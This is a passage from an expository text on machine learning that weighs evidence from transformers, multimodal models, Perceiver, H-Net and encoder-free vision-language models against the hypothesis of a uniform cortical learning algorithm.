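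Control looks like a harder case because an agent has to choose actions whose rewards come later. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned it into a prediction problem for a GPT-type network. They described each moment of recorded play with three tokens: the state of the game, the action taken, and the "return-to-go", the total reward still to come. In a short game with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go at the four steps are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the return-to-go. To make it play well, the experimenter enters a high target return at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The network then produces actions like those in the recorded games that went well.

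Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 500,000 steps of recorded Atari play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player, it scored 267.5 at Breakout, while a leading conventional method scored 211.1. The two had similar scores at Pong and Seaquest, but at Qbert the transformer scored only 15.4 and the conventional method 104.2. In nine tests with simulated walking robots, where 100 is expert performance, the transformer averaged 74.7 and the conventional method 63.9. Imitating only the best episodes could also do well on the robot data, so selective imitation may explain much of the transformer's success.

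*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls difficulty with "trajectory stitching" the central limitation of this approach. Stitching means combining the good opening of one recorded game with the good ending of another. Conventional methods can do this because they estimate how valuable each position is, regardless of who reached it or how the game continued. The transformer's layout carried over to control quite easily, but replacing the usual learning method with pure prediction made stitching harder.

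### One objective, then one set of weights

In all these systems the researchers picked an objective to suit the task. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) instead used a single objective for speech, images and text in *data2vec*, and trained a separate network for each. This setup is very close to the artificial counterpart of a uniform cortex described earlier.

The method uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes the whole input, such as a complete photograph. The student gets the same input with parts blanked out, and has to predict the vectors that the teacher computed at the missing positions, averaged over the teacher's top few layers. Because the target is a set of internal vectors, the objective does not mention words, pixels or speech sounds. After each step, every teacher weight Δ moves slightly towards the matching student weight θ:

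Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.9998, if a teacher weight is 0.5 and the matching student weight is 1.5, one update moves the teacher weight to 0.5002. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student, and the two improve together without labels.

After some training on labelled examples, data2vec's larger image network scored 86.6% on ImageNet, compared with 85.9% for the best earlier single model of that size. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, its smaller speech network got 12.3% of words wrong, compared with 15.6% for wav2vec 2.0, an earlier specialised method. Its text network averaged 82.7 on a set of language tests, close to the 82.5 of a comparable language model. On the small AudioSet collection, data2vec scored 0.345 after pre-training on unlabelled sound alone. Gong and colleagues' network had scored 0.347 on the same collection after pre-training on photographs, and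 0.148 from random weights. A transformer can therefore learn to recognise sounds without pre-training on photographs, if it has a suitable objective.

The researchers still adjusted several things by hand for each kind of data. They hid 60% of an image's patches, 15% of the tokens in a text, and about half of a speech recording. They hid the speech in runs of ten time steps because a single step, a fiftieth of a second, is easier to fill in from its neighbours than a missing word. They also changed how many layers they averaged and how they scaled the targets. The hypothesis allows settings like these to vary from one area of the cortex to another, but evolution would have had to find good values for each.

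DeepMind's Gato went further and used one set of weights for every task. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights on 604 control tasks, along with text and captioned images. They encoded text as numbers from 0 to 31,999, and joint angles and motor commands as numbers from 32,000 to 33,023, and the network predicted the next number in the sequence. Gato captioned photographs, held simple conversations, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the control tasks, it achieved at least half of an expert's score, on a scale where random play scores zero.

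At this size, sharing the weights made Gato worse at Atari games. It reached average human performance or better in 23 games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so in 44. But with the robot arm, Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a network trained for that job alone. Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better, but had kept it small enough to control the robot in real time.

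Reed and colleagues quote Mountcastle on the motor cortex and cite devices that let blind people "see" through electrodes on the tongue as reasons to expect that one network might be enough. But most of Gato's control data came from specialist agents that had learned their tasks separately by trial and error, and Gato learned by imitating them. It shows that one network can store hundreds of skills. This is a weaker result than one learner discovering them all, and an account of the brain needs to explain how skills are discovered.

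### Robots and multimodal models since 2023

*RoboCat* (2023) trained a network of about Gato's size on 250 tasks with several kinds of robot arm, then adapted it to an arm that was not in the training data. Many later robot systems are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained first on images and text and then on robot data. The company Physical Intelligence described one of these, π0.5, in 2025. It first learns to predict movements as tokens, much as it predicts words. A later stage adds a smaller set of weights, used only for movement, that produces smooth commands. The company's robots used it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them.

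By 2026 many large models process text, images and sound through one central network, although their developers often keep the design secret. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail than most. Baidu trained this model of about a trillion weights on text, images, video and sound together from the beginning, whereas many earlier systems added parts for images or sound to a finished language model. The objective is always to predict the next group of tokens. ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture of experts, in which a learned router uses each token's vector, without a modality label, to send the token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. Baidu reports that the model consistently matches or beats specialised systems.

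Outside this common core, the model has many parts specific to one modality. To understand pictures, it combines the outputs of a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A separate tokenizer turns sound into 12.5 tokens per second, and the first part of each token copies features from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Sound has its own output layers, and a separately trained refiner adds fine detail to generated images. The tokens for one version of an image can attend to each other in both directions, while text tokens attend only to earlier ones. During training, Baidu rescaled the errors from each modality to keep any one from dominating.

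Other developers have split the work differently. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026) distinguishes models that turn everything into discrete tokens from hybrids, which keep next-token prediction for reasoning but give images or sound their own objectives or decoders. The first kind is simpler, but its sequences get long and it can lose fine detail. *OmniFocus* (2026) notes that even models with one backbone differ in how they arrange sound and video before feeding them to it, and that some group the two into matching time windows. If engineers were steadily discovering that one uniform design is best, we would expect these differences to shrink, but there is no clear sign of that so far.

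The table lists what each system shared and what its builders changed. "Block" means the design of a transformer layer, and the learning rule is always some form of gradient descent.

| System | Shared | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (2020) | Block and learning rule, as in text transformers | Input patches, objective, output head, data, all weights |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer (2021) | Block, learning rule and starting weights, from an image model | Spectrogram input, data augmentation (masking and mixing clips), output head, data |
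| Decision Transformer (2021) | Block and learning rule, as in GPT | Input layers for returns, states and actions; action output; data; weights for each task |
| data2vec (2022) | Block, learning rule and objective, across three modalities | Input encoders, masking, image augmentation, some settings, data, weights |
| Gato (2022) | Block, learning rule, objective and weights, across all tasks | Tokenizers and embeddings; images serve as input but not as prediction targets |
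| π0.5 (2025) | Block, learning rule and most weights | Image encoder; extra weights and a separate objective for smooth movement |
| ERNIE 5.0 (2026) | Block, learning rule, general objective and pool of experts | Encoders and tokenizers, audio output layers, image refiner, scaling of errors |

Every row of the table includes a change to the input stage, though networks such as Perceiver try to avoid this by accepting nearly raw data. The learning rule is the same in every row. Byrnes's version of cortical uniformity is most definite about the learning rule, so the table fits it fairly well. But engineers chose gradient descent for every system in advance, so none of these demonstrations tested whether a different rule for each modality would have worked better.

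### Frozen language models: a claim and its correction

Gato and ERNIE 5.0 learn from all their modalities during training. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) reported the more surprising result that a network could learn from text alone and then handle images or proteins with its central layers unchanged.

They took GPT-2 and froze its attention and per-position networks, so that further training could not alter them. Only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors could still change, less than 0.1% of the weights. They then trained this small remainder on seven tasks, including:

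- recalling strings of binary digits
- working out nested expressions, where [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] gives 4 (a test called ListOps)
- recognising handwritten digits (MNIST)
- sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), once in patches and once as a string of 1,024 single grey pixels
- predicting how a protein folds

The frozen language model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on each task. It scored 38.4% on ListOps against 38%, and 72.1% on CIFAR-10 against 70.3%. Lu and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model had learned computations that do not depend on the modality. They also pointed out that the networks differed in size. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained transformer had three, because larger ones had been hard to train.

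Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, suspected the learning rate, which is the size of the steps that training takes. Lu and colleagues had used the same value, 0.001, for almost every task. Rothermel and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks, choosing the best for each type of network with data kept apart from the final test. They also fixed a fault in the ListOps software, which had cut off long expressions and dropped the closing brackets, so that nobody could have solved them. These are their results, in per cent correct:

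| Central layers | Starting weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen | From text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Trained | Random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trained | From text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training now beat freezing on every task, mostly by a wide margin. The original learning rate had been just below the point where fully trainable networks broke down. On pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, any lower learning rate tested would have put full training ahead.

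The results still support part of the original claim. Among frozen networks, those trained on text beat random ones on all four tasks. When the whole network was trained, starting from text-trained weights raised the score on the pixel-by-pixel images from 62.0% to 67.8% and helped slightly on MNIST, but gave no advantage on the other two tasks. So training on text gives a network something useful for images, but its central layers have to adapt before it does really well. These results don't count against a uniform cortex, because areas that run the same algorithm needn't share weights.

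In the MNIST column, a network whose central layers were random and frozen got 98% of digits right. A good score on an easy task is therefore very weak evidence of what the shared part of a network contributes.

### Designs that match the transformer

Some of the people who built these systems did not think the transformer was essential. Reed and colleagues wrote that any general sequence model could work for Gato, and that they chose the transformer because it was simple and scaled well. Baevski and colleagues noted that other architectures might work equally well for data2vec. Later comparisons mostly support them, provided the rival designs get similar data and computing power.

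In vision, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformer nearly tied with a convolutional network in 2020, an early hint that other designs could match it. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two designs more thoroughly in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, with computing budgets like those of the large vision transformers. The best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet, and the networks as a group matched the published results of transformers with comparable budgets. Convolutional networks had fallen behind largely because people had stopped training them at that scale.

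Image models can work well without attention or convolution. In 2021, researchers at Google published MLP-Mixer, which uses neither. Each of its layers first combines information from different patches of the image, using learned weights that depend only on the patches' positions, and then processes each patch separately. In a transformer, the attention weights depend on what the patches contain. When both models were trained on the same set of about 300 million images, the largest Mixer scored 87.94% on ImageNet and the Vision Transformer scored 88.55%.

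Sequences such as text are a harder test, and older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal summary, do badly on some of them. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a fully trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did slightly better than the transformer on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images split into patches. But it scored 17.1% on ListOps against the transformer's 38%, and 11.7% on pixel-by-pixel images against 42%. It also failed to learn a simple comparison of two five-digit binary strings. Rothermel and colleagues did not rerun the LSTMs, so nobody knows how much of this gap careful tuning would have closed.

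Newer designs have closed most of it in other ways. State-space models keep a running summary h, which they update with each new input x. In its simplest form the rule is

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the inputs 4, 0 and 2 give summaries of 4, 2 and 3, so older inputs fade. Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, recalculates its equivalents of a and b from each token, so it can retain an important word and let an unimportant one fade quickly. Mamba and two modern recurrent designs, RWKV and xLSTM, roughly match transformers of similar size on language without clearly surpassing them. Mamba's developers also applied it to sound and DNA.

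A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long document, whereas attention can go back to any earlier token. Some recent models therefore combine the two. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has three layers with running summaries for every layer of full attention. It outperformed a full-attention model that Moonshot trained with the same recipe.

These near ties may arise because data and computing power set the limit, and any reasonable architecture gets close to it. The rivals may also be less different than they look, since nearly all of them stack many layers, add each layer's output to its input, and learn by gradient descent. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They froze the central weights of a twelve-layer LSTM at random values, and it scored 11.7% on MNIST, barely better than guessing. When they added each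 layer's output to its input, as transformers do, the score rose to 70.9%. Position vectors raised it to 92.5%, just above the 91.7% of a frozen random transformer. On CIFAR-10, however, the improved LSTM scored only 43.5%, against 61.7% for the transformer, so attention does contribute something of its own.

Either way, the near ties weaken Karpathy's suggestion that evolution found something like the transformer. The cortex might use something like attention or something like a running summary. The transformer's success would favour attention only if running summaries had failed, and they haven't. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that general learners exist and come in several forms. This helps the argument from convergence somewhat, but the rivals in these comparisons needed about as much data as the transformer did.

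The effect on the case for uniformity is harder to judge. If several designs perform equally well, a cortex with something like convolution in visual areas and something like a recurrent network in prefrontal areas could perform as well as a uniform one. But the designs perform equally well mainly when data is plentiful, and a brain that must learn from limited experience may gain more from specialised areas than these results suggest.

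### The hardware lottery

If several designs work about equally well, something other than merit may explain why one of them became dominant. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it happens to suit the chips and software of its day.

The transformer suits graphics chips, which are fastest when they do many multiplications at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one attention operation compares every query with every key, a million comparisons in all. None of them depends on another, so the chip can do them in parallel. An LSTM does far fewer comparisons, but it has to make 1,000 updates in order because each needs the result of the one before, and this leaves much of the chip idle.

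In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) uses this to argue against drawing conclusions about brains from transformers. A design that runs efficiently attracts more experiments, better tools and more investment, which make it more efficient still. After a few years, its popularity can look like a discovery about intelligence. Seol thinks the transformer's spread shows that AI engineers have converged on one design, but gives no reason to think that seeing, hearing and language need the same internal structure. Seol thinks the transformer most resembles the hippocampus, which links the elements of a memory, and would prefer AI systems built from parts with different structures.

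This is a persuasive explanation of the transformer's popularity, and it greatly weakens Karpathy's point that everyone now uses the same network. It doesn't explain why the network works on so many kinds of data. A fast chip lets a design train on more examples, but it doesn't make the predictions correct. Convolutional networks, MLP-Mixer and Mamba run on similar chips and also do well, and Mamba works on more than one modality. The choice of chips also wasn't enough to determine which design won. In 2012, years before the transformer existed, graphics chips helped a convolutional network win the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

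This reply is limited because all these rivals had to run well on graphics chips. Mamba's developers, for example, wrote special software so that its step-by-step updates would run quickly on them. Brains work under different constraints. Neurons fire sparsely and don't wait for a common clock, partly because constant activity would use too much energy. Engineers have built chips that work more like this, such as Intel's Loihi, but researchers have put much less effort into training large general-purpose networks on them. Seol doesn't claim that such chips outperform graphics chips on today's large models. The successful designs are therefore a sample of the general learners that run well on graphics chips, and the cortex may be of a kind that engineers have hardly explored.

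## Experiments that change the input stage

All the systems described so far had a different input stage for each modality. A sceptic can argue that the generality comes from these input stages, because engineers designed them to put the data into a convenient form before the shared layers receive it. Researchers have tested this for images, sound and text by changing the input stage, or removing most of it, and measuring any loss in performance.

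### What an input stage builds in

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes (an English letter takes one byte) and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Once "t" and "h" have become "th", "th" and "e" can become "the". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 units, and its tokens average 4.57 bytes in English, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026). The method is based on the assumption that letters which often occur together belong together. The network receives "the" as a single number, which doesn't show how the word is spelled. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out that engineers fit the tokenizer before they train the language model, and that this training can't change it.

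Dividing an image into patches builds in two assumptions, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) separates. The first is locality, which means that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. The network combines the 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 patch in its first multiplication, while pixels in different patches can interact only later, through attention. The second assumption is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and the network builds this in by multiplying every patch by the same matrix. The position code can add more locality. If it is calculated from sines and cosines of the row and column, neighbouring patches have similar codes from the start. A learned code starts out random, so it doesn't have this bias.

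A spectrogram discards much of the exact timing of the sound wave. Engineers usually make its frequency bands narrower at low frequencies to imitate human hearing.

### Perceiver and the shuffled pixels

The simplest way to avoid patches is to give the network single pixels, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and one ordinary attention operation would need about 2.5 billion comparisons. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) reduces this number by adding a second array of 512 learned vectors, called latents. In its cross-attention, the queries come from the latents, and the keys and values come from the pixels. Each latent can therefore collect information from the whole image, and the number of comparisons falls to 50,176 × 512, or about 26 million. The latents then pass through six ordinary transformer layers, where the amount of computation does not depend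 on the size of the image, before they query the pixels again. The best image model went through this cycle eight times.

Attention ignores order, so Jaegle and colleagues tagged every pixel with its position. The tag, which they call a Fourier code, contains the pixel's two coordinates and the sines and cosines of those coordinates at 64 frequencies. Each pixel therefore has 258 numbers for position and three for colour.

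They then shuffled the pixels of every ImageNet photograph in the same way, after attaching the tags. It is as if someone had cut up each photograph, written every pixel's coordinates on its back, and laid the pieces out again in one fixed, scrambled order. For a fair comparison, they gave the same Fourier codes to a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, and to a Vision Transformer. These are the percentages of photographs that each network classified correctly:

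| Network | Pixels in order | Pixels shuffled | Pixels the first operation can combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 | 49 |
| Vision Transformer, 16 × 16 patches | 76.7 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Plain transformer, images reduced to 64 × 64 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 4,096 |
| Perceiver, Fourier code | 78.0 | 78.0 | 50,176 |
| Perceiver, learned position code | 70.9 | 70.9 | 50,176 |

A shuffled image still contains all the information in the original, because every pixel keeps its tag. The drop in accuracy measures how much a network relies on related pixels being next to each other in the array, rather than on the tags, to identify which pixels belong together. ResNet-50 relies on this arrangement most, since nearly all its layers look at small neighbourhoods. The Vision Transformer relies on it only when forming patches. Both still do far better than chance on shuffled images, so they make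 some use of the tags.

Perceiver's mathematics guarantees the same output for any input order, so its lack of a drop is not a new finding. Its score of 78.0 is more informative. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer score 77.6 and 77.9 without the added Fourier codes, so a network whose layout does not favour neighbouring pixels can match two whose layouts do.

The Fourier code still describes a two-dimensional grid. The last row of the table shows the result of replacing it with a learned code that was given no information about the grid. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points, but the change of code doesn't account for the whole drop. Training became unstable with eight rounds of cross-attention, so this version had only one. The network still classified 70.9% of photographs correctly, having learned the layout of an image entirely from examples.

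Jaegle and colleagues used almost the same design for sound. On AudioSet, Perceiver scored 0.383 with the raw sound wave, cut into short segments, and 0.384 with a spectrogram, so the spectrogram gave it almost no advantage. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer had scored 0.366 when it started from random weights, though with a different training recipe. The best specialised network of the time scored 0.431, partly because its designers used extra tricks to present the data.

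The researchers concede that they still chose the position code for each modality and the random changes, such as cropping, that they made to the training examples. But they argue that a network can learn to ignore a position code, unlike an assumption built into its wiring.

### Single pixels as tokens

Nguyen and colleagues ran a harsher version of the shuffling test on a Vision Transformer, which had no position codes for individual pixels. The shuffling reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position codes but leaving the patches intact reduced accuracy only to 81.2%, so the patches evidently matter much more than the position codes.

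They suspect that shuffling destroys more than locality. Sharing one matrix across patches only helps if the same arrangement of pixels means the same thing in each patch. After shuffling, each patch contains a different random scatter of pixels, so the shared matrix has no common pattern to learn. If they are right, the Vision Transformer's drop in Perceiver's table also overstates how much it needs locality.

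To remove locality alone, they made every pixel a token with a learned position code and left the rest of the transformer unchanged. The pixel tokens did better than patches of 2 by 2 pixels in every comparison. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a small network improved from 83.7% to 86.4%. On ImageNet, at much lower resolution than usual, their largest network improved from 75.6% to 76.9%. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels build in little locality, but the researchers also tried larger patches on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and every reduction in patch size helped.

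Using single pixels as tokens takes much more computation. At normal resolution, it produces 256 times as many tokens as using 16 by 16 patches, so each attention operation makes about 65,000 times as many comparisons. If the number of tokens has to stay the same, single pixels are the worst choice, because the image has to be shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Patches therefore save computation, but a transformer can learn to process images without them.

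### Raw bytes and learned chunks

The equivalent for text is to train on bytes. At 4.57 bytes per token, a plain transformer needs about 21 times as many comparisons to read the same passage. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) reports that, for the same total computing, byte models that predict text from left to right do worse than models with a tokenizer at small budgets. The gap narrows as the budget grows and has nearly closed at around 10²² arithmetic operations. Whether a network can do without a tokenizer also depends partly on its training objective. Models trained to fill in masked text did much worse on bytes, and making them larger didn't reliably help.

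The result of such a comparison can depend on how the models are tested. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, the same tokenizer-based model needed 0.600 bits to predict each byte of computer code in one test, and 0.843 in another where the passages were longer than those it had trained on. The second test made a byte model look better than the tokenizer-based model when it was worse.

A more ambitious approach is to let the network learn its own tokens. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, describe a design called H-Net with three parts. A small encoder reads the bytes, a large main network processes a shortened sequence, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. To shorten the sequence, the network compares each byte's vector with the one before it. Two learned matrices turn the current vector into q and the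 previous one into k, and the probability of a boundary between them is

p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the cosine is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the chunk continues. If it is −0.4, p is 0.7, and because this is at least 0.5, a new chunk begins. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network. A yes-or-no choice gives gradient descent nothing to adjust gradually, so the decoder's input blends neighbouring chunks wherever a boundary is uncertain.

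With the same data and computing power, an H-Net with one level of chunking did as well as a strong tokenizer-based transformer at sizes above a billion weights. A version with two levels, which groups its chunks into larger chunks, matched a transformer twice its size on standard language tests. The advantage was greater where tokenizers work badly. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3, compared with 59.9 for the tokenizer-based transformer. On DNA, networks without chunking needed about 3.6 times as much data as H-Net.

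The learned chunks averaged 4.5 to 5 bytes, similar to ordinary tokens. The designers had set a target for how far the network should compress its input, which makes this similarity less striking. But they did not specify where the boundaries should go, and the network tended to place them between meaningful units. H-Net still has some built-in bias because its outer parts use Mamba layers, which the researchers chose because they are good at compressing. In text, then, learning can replace the hand-made part of the input stage without extra computation, provided the network has a suitable layout.

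### Models without image encoders

Many multimodal models put an image encoder much larger than a patch matrix in front of the shared network. A common choice is SigLIP 2, which has about 400 million weights and was trained by Google to match pictures with their captions.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text and images. Some models received images through a pretrained encoder such as SigLIP 2, and others received the raw colour values of 14 by 14 patches. The raw-pixel models were clearly worse at generating images but only slightly worse at answering questions about images.

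*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap closes with scale by training matched networks of 11 sizes with and without the visual encoder SigLIP 2. The two kinds performed almost identically on pure text. On text about images, the networks without an encoder needed more computing at every scale tested, about 1.6 times as much at the largest. But they improved faster, and extrapolating the fitted curves suggests they would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what training a leading model takes. That point varies a lot by subject. The networks without an encoder are already close to parity on science and mathematics questions, which mostly involve text and simple diagrams, but would take much longer to catch up on describing photographs and reading text in images.

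*Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that used SigLIP 2 with a version that did not. The model with SigLIP 2 led early in training, but the version without it caught up and finished ahead on nine of twelve tests of image understanding, including counting objects (81.7 against 77.8). It remained slightly behind at generating and editing images. Both versions started from a finished language model, so this result does not show that one network can learn vision and language together from scratch.

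Google has gone further with a model it released for general use. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 12 billion weights that Google trained from scratch without encoders. A single matrix multiplication with 35 million weights replaces an image encoder of 550 million. For sound, another matrix replaces an encoder of 305 million weights. It takes 40-millisecond slices of the raw wave, each a list of 640 numbers. The model still adds a two-dimensional position code to images, but sound needs no extra code because its slices are already in order.

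Images helped encoder-free networks predict the accompanying text better than they could from text alone, and the benefit grew with scale. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of these networks, one with real images and one with identical blank tokens in their place. The networks given blanks had a prediction error about 3% higher at the smallest training budget and 8% higher at the largest.

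When the image encoder is removed, a general network can learn to do the encoder's work in its shared layers. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that their networks learned about images slowly at first and then improved suddenly. In one network, the share of a middle layer's attention that went to image tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65 over this period. After training, the early layers transformed image tokens heavily while treating text much as before, and a limited set of experts handled more of the image tokens.

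Processing images in shared layers is less efficient than using a separate encoder, however. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares an encoder-free network with one whose image encoder also started from random weights. The encoder-free network needed about twice as many additional weights as the encoder contained to perform equally well on questions about images. So part of an encoder's advantage comes from having weights reserved for vision, even without earlier training.

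### Retina, cochlea and thalamus

Defenders of uniformity can also reply that brains have input stages of their own. In each human eye, more than 100 million light-sensitive cells feed only about a million fibres of the optic nerve. Many of the retina's output cells respond more to the contrast between a small spot and its surroundings than to brightness. In the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, each place along a membrane responds most strongly to a particular frequency. Cells in the brainstem then compare the timing and loudness of sounds at the two ears, which helps locate them. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex through different parts of the thalamus, which filters them.

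Cortical uniformity is a claim about what happens after the input stage. Needing patches for images and frequency bands for sound doesn't by itself make a transformer less general than the cortex is supposed to be. In the rewired ferrets, for example, the auditory cortex received signals that the retina had already processed, so the visual input stage stayed the same and only the tissue behind it differed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues similarly put an image input stage in front of the layers of a text transformer.

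The cortex's wiring also provides a good deal of information about position. Jaegle and colleagues compare their tags to "labelled lines" in the nervous system, where the meaning of a signal depends on which fibre carries it. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in primary visual cortex, and most connections within the cortex are short. This favours comparisons between nearby points, as dividing an image into patches does. A uniform cortex therefore wouldn't need to cope with shuffled pixels as Perceiver does, so the Vision Transformer's failure on them is only weak evidence against it as a model of such a cortex.

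### Thin and thick input stages

This reply does not cover everything that engineers put in front of a shared network. Tong and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer of SigLIP 2 to test how easily it could identify what a photograph shows. The classifier got 12.8% of ImageNet photographs right using the first layer and 86.3% using the last. Most of the processing needed to recognise objects therefore takes place between those layers, and in people the visual cortex does much of that processing. A system with SigLIP 2 in front is thus more like the rest of the cortex with a finished visual cortex attached than like a cortex with a retina attached.

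An input stage can be called thin if it only converts or rearranges the signal, and thick if it has already learned to recognise things. For images, Tong and colleagues' classifier is a rough test of the difference.

| Input stage | Processing before the shared layers | Nearest counterpart in the brain | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels or patches with a position code | One learned matrix | The retina, which does more | Thin |
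| Spectrogram | A fixed analysis by frequency | The cochlea | Thin |
| Byte-pair tokenizer | Merging of frequent letter sequences | None below the cortex | Simple, but does some of the cortex's work |
| Pretrained image encoder | Dozens of learned layers | The retina and much of visual cortex | Thick |
| Tokens copied from a speech recogniser | Many learned layers | The cochlea and much of auditory cortex | Thick |

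The input stages of the Vision Transformer and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer do little processing, so the objection hardly applies to them. ERNIE 5.0 processes both images and sound heavily before they reach its shared layers, so its success is weaker evidence of what those layers could learn from raw signals. Gemma 4's encoder-free version is better evidence of that.

Even a thick input stage can be consistent with uniformity. SigLIP 2 is a vision transformer trained by gradient descent, so it shares much of its layout and its learning rule with the language model it feeds. Using it rules out only the stronger claim that a single set of weights learned to process both images and text. A convolutional encoder, such as one of the two in ERNIE 5.0, is more of a problem for uniformity because its designers gave vision a separate layout.

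Language is the hardest case to interpret. No organ below the cortex delivers words or letters. Words reach people as sound or light, and a child has to learn where one ends and the next begins. A tokenizer does part of that job before training starts, though it does very little computation. H-Net shows that a network can learn to divide up text by itself, but its input bytes are still clean, typed symbols. A network that learned language from the raw sound of speech alone would be a closer parallel to how people learn it.

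## Experiments on sharing weights between modalities

Gato and ERNIE 5.0 learn every modality in one pool of weights. A cortex that runs one algorithm wouldn't need to share weights this way, but experiments on weight sharing are still relevant. They show what happens to copies of one design that learn from different data, and whether the same settings suit text, images and sound. If each modality needed a very different setup to learn well, a cortex with one algorithm would learn some modalities poorly.

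### Separate weights for each modality

Tong and colleagues tested a modified transformer in which text and image tokens share attention as usual, but each layer has two per-position networks, one for text and one for images. Each token uses only one of the two, so the amount of computation stays the same.

Separating the weights by modality cut perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from 16 equally likely ones. A score for how well generated images match their descriptions rose from 0.45 to 0.47. These gains are modest, and some of the improvement may have nothing to do with modality, because the separated model has 2.3 billion weights in total while the shared one has 1.5 billion, and networks with more weights usually predict better.

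The earlier *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separated the modalities further. It gave text, images and speech their own copies of nearly every weight, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so the modalities exchanged information only through attention. In the largest comparison on text and images, the separated model matched a fully shared one with 55.8% of the training computation. When the researchers added speech, it matched the shared model's speech results with 37.2% of the computation. They also trained a mixture of experts with four sub-networks per layer and more total weights than the separated model. It did worse than the separated model, especially on images and speech, so extra weights alone don't explain the gain.

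Liang and colleagues also examined the vectors inside a fully shared model. Text, image and speech tokens formed distinct clusters in the early, middle and late layers they looked at. Training had therefore kept the modalities partly separate, even though the network processed all tokens with the same weights.

In 2026 Tong and colleagues compared the same approaches and got the opposite ranking. Their mixture of experts reached a perplexity of 12.49 and beat the Mixture-of-Transformers design on both text and images. The number of experts may explain the reversal. Liang and colleagues used four large experts, while Tong and colleagues settled on 256 small ones, with each token using 16, after finding that many small experts gave much better results than a few large ones. But the model with 256 experts also has about 13.6 billion weights, so its lead could come from size as well as better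 routing.

### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture of experts such as ERNIE 5.0, the router and its parallel sub-networks, the experts, take the place of a layer's single per-position network. For each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights, as it does in attention.
3. The router keeps the few highest weights, usually rescales them so that they add up to 1 again, and ignores the other experts.
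4. Each selected expert processes the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token and keeps the top two. Softmax converts the scores to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router rescales the first two to 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

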